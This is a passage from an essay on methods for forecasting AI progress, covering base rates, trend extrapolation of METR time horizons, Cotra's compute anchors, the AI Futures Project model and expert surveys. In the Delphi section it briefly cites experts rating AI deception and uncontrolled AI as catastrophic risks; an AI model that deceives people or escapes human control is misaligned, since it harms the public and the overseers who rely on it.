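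To choose a first-trial probability, Davidson looked at four reference classes. The one he found most informative was ambitious technologies that a serious scientific field was trying to build. He listed 11 successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, and allowed for the failures missing from such a list. His estimates from this class ranged from about 1/300 on cautious assumptions to 1/50 on optimistic ones. The second class, technologies that transformed work and society, is so rare that it suggested a probability below 1/130. The third was the perhaps ten other transformative technologies that scientists were trying to build in 2020. Few of these were likely to arrive within a decade, so he inferred a ceiling of about 1/100. The best data were on the fourth class, notable mathematical conjectures, of which about one in 170 was solved each year, but he considered these the least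 like AGI. That rate also comes from a time when people did the proving, and it is probably too low even for mathematics since the AI proofs of 2026.

Davidson settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central figure, and called all four arguments fairly weak. The central figure gives a 4% chance of AGI by 2036 if trials are years, 8% if they are increases in research and 15% if they are increases in computing power. He derived the last two partly from how fast each input was growing compared with other fields. He then mixed the three and gave a 10% initial weight to AGI being impossible, setting the weights by intuition. The result was 8% by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%, and 20% by 2100.

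A commenter on *Grokking semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, a visual guide to Davidson's framework, objected that AGI has no clear "first trial", so it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson answers that the trials need not be real, and that one can read the framework as a spread of guesses about the total time or effort AGI will take. He also tried models in which researchers must complete several steps in order. These gave AGI much lower odds in the early decades, but after about fifty years their estimates were within a factor of two of the simple model's.

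A more serious limitation is that the framework ignores how capable AI has become short of AGI. Davidson asks what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956 and knew only how much research and computing had gone into AI, and that AGI had not arrived. They would give the same forecast in 2026 whether AI could prove the Riemann Hypothesis or barely play chess. Davidson meant the resulting 8% as a starting point for people to adjust, not as his full view of the evidence.

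### Which class does AI belong to?

Hájek describes the difficulty behind all these choices in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. We can classify the same event in several ways, and its probability can change with the classification. A sixty-year-old smoker who runs marathons has one chance of dying within ten years when classed as a smoker and another when classed as a marathon runner. Combining the classes doesn't always solve the problem, because few people may belong to both. Philosophers usually treat this as a problem for those who define probability as frequency, but Hájek argues that versions of it affect the other main interpretations too, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief.

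An insurer can tolerate the reference class problem because it makes thousands of predictions and can check which classifications work, but the arrival of advanced AI is a single case. *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce the problem across many predictions but can't solve it for a single one.

The choice of reference class matters even more when estimating whether AI will cause human extinction. The table applies Laplace's rule to four classes from this debate. If $n$ past cases include $s$ extinctions, the rule gives a probability of $(s+1)/(n+2)$ that the next case will be one. The counts of technologies and predictions are invented round numbers.

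| Reference class | Cases | Extinctions | Laplace's rule gives |
|---|---|---|---|
| New technologies | 1,000 | 0 | 0.1% |
| Predictions of doom | 200 | 0 | 0.5% |
| The Industrial Revolution | 1 | 0 | 33% |
| Human species that met a more capable one | 4 | 4 | 83% |

None of these estimates deserves much trust. The Industrial Revolution is usually a reassuring comparison, since humanity came through it far richer, but it gives 33% because a single case barely moves the rule from its initial 50%. The last row counts Neanderthals, Denisovans and two small island species, all of which disappeared after *Homo sapiens* evolved. Researchers still dispute how much our ancestors were to blame, and if the row counted all mammals instead, most of the species in it would be survivors. The record of doom predictions is also biased, since only failed forecasts of extinction can be counted.

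Someone who expects AI to remain a tool will favor the first row, and someone who expects it to pursue its own aims will favor the last. Those expectations are a large part of what the two disagree about, so neither can settle the argument by citing a base rate. Some critics conclude that AI risk has no usable reference class and therefore no usable probability.

More data might not help. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal discusses a study of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, whose death tolls followed a clear statistical pattern. Extending that pattern to the whole human population gives a three-in-a-billion chance of extinction by terrorism in 50 years. But the death tolls in the data span three powers of ten and the extension adds seven more, so a slight bend in the curve could make the estimate a thousand times smaller. Similar data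 on deaths from AI would also be limited because they would describe current systems, while the worry is about future ones.

### The dispute over the outside view

Despite these problems, people often say that "the outside view" makes dramatic change from AI unlikely. Kokotajlo (2021), in *Taboo “Outside View”*, objects that people now use the phrase for many different methods, including using reference classes, extending trends, deferring to experts, correcting for a suspected bias and dismissing ideas that sound strange. One well-known model of AI progress appears on both his list of outside views and his list of inside views. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class.

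The evidence for the outside view comes mostly from cases like rail projects, with many similar examples and known outcomes. Kokotajlo criticises people for using that evidence to lend credibility to methods it does not cover. He does not object to reference classes, but recommends that people name the specific method they are using. This makes it easier to recognise "This sounds like science fiction" as a reaction rather than a statistic.

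Some readers thought Kokotajlo went too far in advising people to give up the term "outside view". One reviewer wrote that remembering to take an outside view had often made their own beliefs more accurate, and that misuse is a poor reason to give up a term. Another kept both terms, using "outside" for reasoning from patterns and "inside" for reasoning from mechanisms, without assuming either was better. Kokotajlo called the first reviewer's milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

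Even a rough base rate can help forecasters avoid overconfidence, including the kind that looks like modesty. titotal imagines a man who knows nothing about supervolcanoes and gives Yellowstone a 5% chance of a giant eruption within 50 years, because anything lower would seem overconfident to him. The scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000.

For AGI, the base rate determines how strong the other evidence must be to justify a given forecast. To go from the 2.6% in Davidson's framework to a 50% chance of AGI in the next ten years, a forecaster needs evidence that is about 37 times as likely if AGI is coming in that time as if it is not. Starting from Laplace's 12%, the evidence need only be about seven times as likely. The proofs of 2026 might be strong enough evidence, but to argue that they are, a forecaster has to explain how skill at mathematics relates to the rest of human work, which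 cannot be inferred from a count of past failures.

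## Extrapolating trends and building models on them

Unlike a count of years without AGI, trend extrapolation takes account of how AI has improved. The forecaster picks something measurable, plots it over time and assumes that it will go on changing in the same way. Many technologies improve by a roughly constant percentage each year, which on an ordinary chart gives a curve that soon runs off the page. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor, the curve becomes a straight line. If a quantity doubles every $D$ months, the number of months it takes to grow from $h$ to $H$ is:

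$$D \times \log_2\left(\frac{H}{h}\right)$$

Extending the line is easy. It is harder to work out how wrong it might be.

### How extrapolation errors grow

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, studied this problem using the costs of past technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost as a random walk with drift:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

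Here $y_t$ is the log of the cost in year $t$, $\mu$ is the average yearly change and $n_t$ is a random shock. Someone who fits a straight line to the data treats a bad year as a temporary departure from the line. In a random walk the effect of a bad year is permanent, because next year's change starts from this year's cost.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, Farmer and Lafond took the average yearly change over the last $m$ years, multiplied it by $\tau$ and added the result to today's value. New shocks then pile up, which adds an error variance proportional to $\tau$. The estimated slope is also slightly off, and because that mistake repeats every year, its contribution grows with $\tau^2$. Leaving out a correction for short records, the expected squared error is:

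$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

$K$ is the typical size of a yearly shock. With five years of data, the bracket equals 10 for a forecast five years ahead and 100 for one twenty years ahead, so the typical error is about three times as large for the twenty-year forecast.

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula by making forecasts from past dates using only earlier data. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies ranging from transistors to Japanese beer. The errors grew with the forecast horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted, because a year of unusually fast or slow progress tends to be followed by another like it. Adjusting for this pattern by the same amount for every technology made the formula fit the data.

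They then applied the adjusted formula to solar panels, whose price had fallen by about 10% a year to $0.82 per watt in 2013. Extending the trend to 2030 gave a median price of about 15 cents, but the 95% range ran from about 2 cents to more than a dollar. The forecast gave about a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

These results probably make extrapolation look more accurate than it is. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record, including nuclear power, which had become more expensive. A forecaster halfway through the record would not have known which ones to drop. Even among the remaining 53, there was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast at horizons of more than 11 years.

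It is also unclear whether progress should be plotted against time. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles, while under the generalised Moore's law it falls by a fixed percentage each year. Nagy and colleagues compared these and other rules in 2013, and *Technological Parasitism* (2019) quotes their finding that Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law "not far behind". A later test, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), also gave Wright's law only a slight advantage, and in most cases the two rules erred in the same direction by similar amounts. Both rules predict the same curve when production grows at a steady rate, but their predictions differ when that growth speeds up or slows down. A trend in AI that depends on fast-growing spending could likewise break if the growth in spending changes.

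### METR's time horizon

AI has no obvious equivalent of cost per watt. Scores on a test stop being useful once models get nearly everything right, and a rise from 60% to 80% doesn't show how much more a model can do. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, proposed the 50% time horizon as an alternative in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). A model's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person needs to do tasks that the model completes successfully half the time.

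METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals to do over a hundred tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and usually sets each task's length to the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts. A model then attempts each task six times. METR fits an S-shaped curve to the results, showing how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore measures how hard the tasks are, and the model may finish them in a fraction of that time.

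Suppose a model has a horizon of one hour, and a forecaster wants to know when models will reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. That takes $\log_2 167$, or about 7.4 doublings, which would take about 52 months if the horizon doubles every seven months and about 30 if it doubles every four. The forecast also depends on the required success rate. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) extrapolated a 170-day doubling time and projected that models would complete month-long tasks at 80% reliability in four years. At 50% reliability, starting from GPT-5's horizon of 2 hours and 17 minutes, the same doubling time gives just under three years.

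The trend has since sped up. In January 2026, METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days over the whole record, which begins in 2019, but at 130.8 days for models since 2023. By May the tasks were too short to measure the best models, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. It added much longer tasks for its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the doubling time is about 3.6 months. At that rate, models would be able to finish tasks that take a person a working month after two more doublings, or in about seven months.

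To draw a conclusion about society from this line, a forecaster has to assume that the trend will continue, that the time horizon tracks real ability, and that this ability will have effects outside the test.

### Whether the trend will continue

The record of AI progress is short, so the slope of its trend is uncertain. If the error formula for technology costs also held for AI, error in estimating the slope would account for half the expected squared error of a forecast made seven years ahead from seven years of data. Using only the data since 2023 would roughly double that part of the error, unless the trend changed around then, in which case the older data are misleading. Farmer and Lafond got better forecasts of technology costs from longer records, but for AI in 2026 the shorter record has given better ones.

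Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who now works at METR, describes her own experience of this in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*. The trend from 2019 to 2025 implied a horizon of slightly under 20 hours by the end of 2026. In January she raised that to 24 hours to allow for faster recent progress, and gave an 80% chance that the horizon would be below about 40 hours. Soon afterwards METR estimated about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. In November it reported a horizon of a working week, which is close to her upper figure, although the tasks had changed by then.

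Growth could also be faster than exponential, with each doubling taking less time than the last. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time, the time horizon grows from an hour to a working month in about 22 months instead of 30, and becomes infinite after 40 months. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than such a curve, but that was before AI was doing much of the research. METR also rejected a curve that levels off, because there was no sign of slowing, but noted that the early part of such a curve looks exponential. We therefore can't predict from the data when a slowdown will come. Redwood Research expected growth in computing power to start slowing towards the end of its four-year extrapolation, and had little confidence in extending the line that far.

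### What the time horizon measures

Even if the line stays straight, progress may not be steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 26 models on 228 tasks without assuming that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time it takes a human. Among tasks that take humans between 2 and 30 minutes, longer ones were barely harder for the models. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore much easier than going from 30-minute tasks to five-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

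The doubling time of METR's time horizons is less sensitive to measurement error than the horizons are. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the times humans took to complete the tasks, and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. This makes sense because multiplying every task's length by the same number moves the trend line up or down without changing its slope. Plausible systematic errors could make the horizons 2.3 times too high or too low, which would shift the date of any milestone by about five months at a four-month doubling time. It would be more worrying if stronger people attempted the harder tasks, because that could change the slope. ErnestScribbler could not test this without more data from METR.

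A larger question is how well the tasks represent other work. They are self-contained, have clear instructions, and can be marked by a computer. METR compares its human times to those of a new hire or a freelancer, since someone who already knew a project would often be faster. It found similar exponential trends in other fields but very different time horizons. Models also did worse on messier tasks, and their performance dropped substantially when METR judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

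The November update tested this more directly. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments. One likely reason is that developers can train models by trial and error when a computer can check the answer, which is much harder for a skill like choosing a research direction. Forecasters should therefore be less confident in using the time horizon to predict progress in automated research than in software.

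### Cotra's biological anchors

In a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, before anyone measured AI time horizons, Cotra used trends in computing power to try to predict when someone would be able to afford to train transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution's. Nobody knew how much computation the training would take, so she estimated it using comparisons with biology.

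She assumed that the human brain performs the equivalent of about $10^{15}$ basic calculations a second. A 32-year-old has lived for about a billion seconds, so their brain has performed about $10^{24}$ calculations. This "lifetime" anchor was the lowest of six. The highest was about $10^{41}$, for all the computation done by animals' nervous systems throughout evolution. Three others were estimates of how much training an artificial neural network roughly as powerful as the brain would need. That amount depends on how long the network must act before it gets feedback on its performance. The last anchor based the size of the network on the amount of information in the human genome.

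Cotra gave each anchor a wide range, since machine learning might be far less efficient than biology, and then weighted them. She gave the three neural network anchors a combined 65%, the genome and evolution anchors 10% each, and the lifetime anchor 5%. She assigned the remaining 10% to the possibility that none of the anchors would be enough.

Finally, Cotra compared this requirement with what developers could afford. She assumed that the price of computation would halve about every two and a half years, and that better algorithms would halve the amount needed every two to three years. She also assumed that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit set by the size of the economy. The comparison gave a median date of about 2050.

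In 2021 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that people had been making this kind of forecast for decades and it had never worked. He pointed out that the brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would predict that AGI will arrive once computers can draw 20 watts. He argued that brains and AI systems use computation so differently that knowing how much one needs is almost no help in estimating how much the other needs. The amount an AI needs depends on what its designers know, and a new idea could suddenly reduce it.

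Karnofsky replied that the report estimated when brute-force training with known methods might become affordable, which did not require AI to resemble a brain. He argued that a better method would only bring the date forward, so he read the report as a rough upper bound on how long transformative AI would take rather than as an attempt to pinpoint a date. This is a good answer to the complaint about new ideas, but it still assumes that brute force would be enough, and the biological comparisons are the main reason to think that a particular amount of computation would suffice.

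The assumption about algorithms has proved the least accurate. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the computation a language model needs to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. Suppose transformative AI needs a million times more computation than developers can afford, a gap of about 20 doublings. With Cotra's rates for prices and spending, and algorithms that halve the requirement every two and a half years, closing the gap takes about 15 years. If algorithms halve the requirement every eight months instead, it takes about eight years.

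In 2022, Cotra moved her own median to about 2040. A contributor to *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, a discussion on the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects more broadly to the focus on dates. The contributor argues that people trying to foresee the industrial revolution would have done better to ask what it would look like than when it would come, and that most of the effort spent on AGI dates should likewise go into understanding what AGI would be.

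### The AI Futures Project's timelines model

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, tries to model how AI speeds up its own development. In its model, computing power and research make AI systems more capable. More capable systems automate first coding and then "research taste", the skill of choosing which experiments to run. This speeds up research, which makes the systems more capable still. The group runs the simulation many times with different values for the uncertain inputs, and each forecaster then adjusts the resulting distribution by judgement.

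The model requires an estimate of how capable AI must be to reach its first milestone, the Automated Coder, a system so useful that a leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than give up AI for coding. The group originally set this level using METR's time horizon. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explains that in April 2026 Kokotajlo cut the horizon he thought necessary from three years of work to one, mostly because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. He also shortened his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to four. His median for the Automated Coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028.

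By August the group saw "huge weaknesses" in this method. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit that it is unclear what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. An uplift of 1 means no speedup, so they assume the excess over 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's central guesses were a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required uplift of 20. The excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028.

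The starting value is very uncertain, though. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. With the other two guesses unchanged, a starting value of 1.2 moves the date to about May 2029, and a value of 4 moves it to September 2027. The three forecasters' overall views in August differed even more, particularly about how late the Automated Coder might come. All these dates assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

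| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Less than three months later, METR published a study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Its main estimate, as summarised in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), was that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. METR guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) inferred that AI alone had made progress 1.7 times as fast, which put the speed-up five months ahead of the scenario in *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander et al., 2025). Even Kokotajlo's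 version of the model, the most aggressive in the group, had given less than a 4% chance to a speed-up that large by November.

The group responded by keeping only the simulation runs that matched the new estimate. In those runs, the median date for a Superhuman AI Researcher was February 2027. This milestone is reached when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. All the forecasters now expect the milestone in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down, and they give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

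This update may be less reliable than the agreement between its methods suggests. Several of the extrapolations use figures from the same company over about a year, so a mistake in those figures would affect all of them. METR's estimate influenced the forecasters most, but METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed from the public version most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

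Filtering the simulations is the right response if the model is sound and some of its inputs were set too low. But a result that the model made so improbable is also a reason to suspect the model, and if the model is flawed, the remaining runs may be no better a guide than the discarded ones. The group looked for the cause and reached no firm conclusion, though titotal had criticised the structure of an earlier version. Still, the model predicted too little acceleration, so its failure is hardly a reason to return to the later dates. Cotra (2026) calculates in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year.

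### From ability to social effects

The step from what AI can do to how it changes society has the least evidence behind it. Even inside an AI company, making researchers twice as productive does not double the pace of progress, because experiments also need computing power. Lifland and colleagues stress that speeding up overall progress 1.7-fold would require much more than a 1.7-fold gain in employees' productivity.

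Outside those companies the connection is weaker. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* says people share the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR says an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can automate all jobs, since most jobs involve dealing with other people and have goals that no program can score. Cotra's 2020 report has a similar gap. It defines transformative AI by its effect on the world but calculates when someone could afford to train it, so the date could be wrong even if every computation figure were right.

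Revenue is closer to a measure of social effect, because customers pay only for what they expect to use. By early 2026, Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, was earning at an annual rate of more than $2.5 billion. That suggests many programmers find it valuable, but it doesn't show how much more software they produce or what happens to their jobs. The AI Futures Project has instead extrapolated revenue to predict when AI will be able to automate coding.

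## Asking experts

No measured trend links the abilities of AI systems to their future effects on jobs, so forecasters often ask people who know the field. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting probabilities or estimates from these experts. In the simplest version, an open survey, researchers send many experts the same questions and combine the answers. In more structured methods, the experts respond to one another's reasoning or first answer test questions with known answers.

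### The AI Impacts surveys

AI Impacts, a research group, ran its first survey of AI researchers in 2016 and has run three more since. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 survey, which was answered by 2,778 people who had published at one of six leading AI venues in the previous year. For each milestone they were asked about, respondents gave three points, each pairing a year with a probability. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's points and averaged the curves.

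Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their averaged forecast reached a 50% chance in 2047. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Their averaged forecast reached a 50% chance only in 2116.

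These dates are in the wrong order. An occupation is made up of tasks, so machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, and the date for occupations should be no later than the date for tasks. Each individual may still have been consistent, because the team asked 1,714 people about tasks and a different 774 about occupations. But it chose who got which question at random, so the two groups should have held similar views, and the 69-year gap must come mostly from how the team asked.

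Grace and colleagues don't know what caused the gap between the two groups' answers. The occupations group had first considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had tried to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Only the tasks group was told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Some respondents may also have pictured employers adopting the machines, although both questions were about feasibility. Similar gaps appeared in 2016 and 2022.

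The answers about extinction have a smaller inconsistency of the same kind. The median respondent gave a 5% chance that advanced AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. When the question named one cause, humans' inability to control AI, the median rose to 10%, though the outcome can't be more likely from one cause than from all causes together.

### Asking for a year or a probability

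The team also worded the questions in two ways. In the fixed-probabilities wording, respondents said how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years wording, they gave the chance that it would happen within, for example, 10, 20 and 40 years. The 50% date for machines doing every task was 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities wording and 34 years away in the fixed-years wording, although someone with settled beliefs would give consistent answers to both.

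Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, found an even clearer case in the raw answers about retail salespeople. About 85% of respondents who were asked for the year when the probability would reach 50% named 2043 or earlier, but only about half of those asked for the probability by 2043 gave 50% or more. This may be because people treat the numbers in a question as hints about what answer is reasonable. Nobody knows which wording is more accurate, so Grace and colleagues gave them equal weight.

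Wording can matter far more when probabilities are small. In work the Forecasting Research Institute published in 2023, members of the public who answered in percentages gave a median 5% chance of human extinction by 2100. Others, who saw examples of very unlikely events and then answered in odds, gave a median below one in ten million.

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 answers to see how much the headline dates depended on the analysts' choices. He merged the tasks and occupations questions, took the median of respondents' probabilities instead of the mean, and used curves that passed exactly through each person's three points. The change of curve made little difference. The table gives the years in which each version reaches a 20%, 50% and 80% chance. (His figure for occupations is slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

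| Version | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks, original method | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Occupations, original method | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together, Adamczewski's method | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Merging the questions discourages people from quoting only the earlier date, which Adamczewski found they did far more often. But the result answers a question nobody was asked, and if the original answers contradict each other, a date between them isn't necessarily better than either. His 80% date is earlier than both originals because he also used the median, which ignores how far the doubters are from everyone else. Adamczewski has very low confidence that the median is an improvement.

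He is much surer that reports should show how widely the experts disagreed. On the merged question, the middle half of respondents gave probabilities between 1% and 60% for 2048, and between 25% and 100% for 2103. On occupations alone, the forecasts for 2080 and 2100 formed large clusters near zero and near certainty, so an average between them represents almost nobody's view.

### Who answered

About 15% of the roughly 20,000 researchers contacted for the 2023 survey took part. In a comment on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024), a reader called lilly objected that researchers unconcerned about AI risk may not have opened the survey, and that they would have answered differently.

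AI Impacts' *FAQ* describes precautions against a skewed sample. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and respondents could receive $50. About 95% of those who answered one question reached the end. People who had thought "very little" or "a little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction as everyone else, 5%, so activists can't have produced that figure by answering in large numbers. Women responded at about two-thirds of the average rate and expected less extreme outcomes, but they were only about a tenth of the population surveyed.

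These are good checks, but they can't show what the other 85% think. For the dates, non-response is probably a smaller problem than the choice of question. Changing the question moved the forecast by 69 years, and the missing researchers would have to be a very unusual group to move it that far.

### The forecast for mathematics

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would solve "long-standing unsolved problems in mathematics", such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years, by about 2050. AI Impacts asked again in December 2024 and published the report in September 2026. *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that the median of more than 1,000 researchers was about 2054.

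OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof in the month the report came out. Todd writes that by October, AI had solved hundreds more important open problems. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann Hypothesis followed in November. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on the same day, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger solution to the Navier–Stokes problem.

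A median of 2054 still leaves some chance of 2026. If the chance had been the same every year, a 50% chance within 30 years would imply about a 4.5% chance within two. Events that unlikely do happen, but the figure is low enough to count against the forecast. The error probably came from a belief that many researchers shared. Todd, who gave a 7% chance of a solution by December 2027, says he had expected a larger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. Anyone who assumed the same would have made the same mistake, so asking more people who shared that assumption would not have corrected it.

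### Delphi

Researchers at the RAND Corporation, a think tank that worked for the US Air Force, developed the Delphi method in the early 1950s to pool experts' knowledge without a meeting, where people may defer to the most senior or insistent person. Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described the first experiment in 1963. They asked seven experts to take the role of a Soviet planner and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut American munitions output by a set amount.

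The experts never met. Each answered a questionnaire and explained their reasoning. Dalkey and Helmer then passed on the considerations the experts had raised and the information they had requested, without saying who had raised what, and asked for new estimates. They sent five questionnaires at roughly weekly intervals. The first estimates ranged from 50 bombs to 5,000, and the last from 167 to 360.

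Nobody found out the right number, so the experiment showed that the experts had moved towards agreement but not whether they were accurate. Harold Sackman, who also worked at RAND, made this his central criticism in a hostile review in 1974. He argued that Delphi studies used loosely worded questions, chose experts by no clear standard, and nudged them towards the middle by showing them what the group thought. Anonymity protected people from social pressure, but it meant nobody had to defend a careless answer. He recommended that organisations stop using the standard method until someone had shown it to be scientifically sound.

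Later experiments used questions with checkable answers. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed them in 1999 and found that Delphi groups were more accurate than a simple combination of separate opinions in twelve studies, less accurate in two, and tied in two. This answers part of Sackman's criticism. But many of the experiments asked students to estimate almanac facts, and someone in the group may have known roughly what the answer was. It is less clear that exchanging reasons helps when nobody in the group has such knowledge.

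Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ran a three-round Delphi study in late 2025 with 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk. In each round, the experts gave ratings and reasons, saw other people's, and could revise their own. They spread their probabilities over five levels of harm. The highest level, "catastrophic", meant harm such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. Assuming organisations and governments took no new precautions, the panel gave 18 of the risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. It gave the most severe risk, AI with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design, a 21.5% chance.

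These numbers are hard to interpret together. If 18 of the risks each had a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years, the other six each had a 5% chance, and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe in that time would be $1 - 0.9^{18}\times0.95^{6}$, or 89%. But the categories overlap, and one disaster could count under several of them, so the experts may have meant a far lower overall chance. The panel's figures imply only that it is at least 21.5%.

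The threshold adds to the difficulty because either a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion would meet it. US agencies value preventing one death at roughly $10 million when they assess regulations, which makes a million deaths about a hundred times as bad as a $100 billion loss. An expert thinking of an expensive cyberattack could therefore give the same rating as one thinking of a pandemic. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that the thresholds may not be equivalent, and describe the percentages as a summary of expert belief. The ranking of risks is probably more useful than the percentages.

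### Cooke's classical model

Delphi weights every expert equally. In the 1980s Roger Cooke, a mathematician at Delft University of Technology, began developing a method that weights experts by how well they do on a test. Besides the questions of interest, the experts answer "seed" questions from the same field, often ten or more, whose answers the organisers know or will soon learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which they think the true answer has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

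These three values divide the possible answers into four intervals, into which the truth should fall 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. If $p_i$ are those expected shares and $s_i$ are the shares observed over $N$ seed questions, the mismatch is:

$$D = 2N\sum_{i=1}^{4} s_i \ln\frac{s_i}{p_i}$$

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a mismatch at least this large by chance. It is approximately the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds $D$. With 20 seed questions, an expert gets a perfect score of 1 if two answers fall outside the 5–95% range, one on each side, and the rest split evenly about the median. With the same even split, the score falls to 0.10 if six answers fall outside the range and to 0.00014 if ten do.

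An expert could get a good calibration score by giving very wide ranges, so Cooke also measures informativeness, or how concentrated an expert's distributions are compared with a flat spread over all plausible values. An expert's weight is calibration multiplied by informativeness, or zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Informativeness usually varies much less between experts than calibration does, so an expert can't make up for frequent misses by giving narrow ranges.

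Testing experts is worthwhile because many score poorly. Abigail Colson and Cooke reported in 2018 that 227 of the 320 experts in 33 recent studies had calibration scores below 0.05, the level at which statisticians would normally reject the idea that someone is well calibrated. Half of the 320 scored below 0.005.

It is harder to show that the weights improve forecasts of the quantities people care about, because the true values often never become known. In 2017 Colson and Cooke therefore used cross-validation, setting the weights with some of the seed questions and testing them on the rest. When they used 80% of the questions to set the weights, performance weights beat equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, performance weights would win at least that often with a probability of about 0.001.

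Performance-weighted forecasts had the advantage because they were about twice as informative as equally weighted ones, though their calibration on the held-out questions was somewhat worse. In 2008, Robert Clemen had left out one seed question at a time and found no clear advantage for performance weights, but Cooke considered that procedure biased against them. The evidence favours Cooke's method on his own combined measure of calibration and informativeness, but someone who cares most about avoiding surprises might still choose equal weights.

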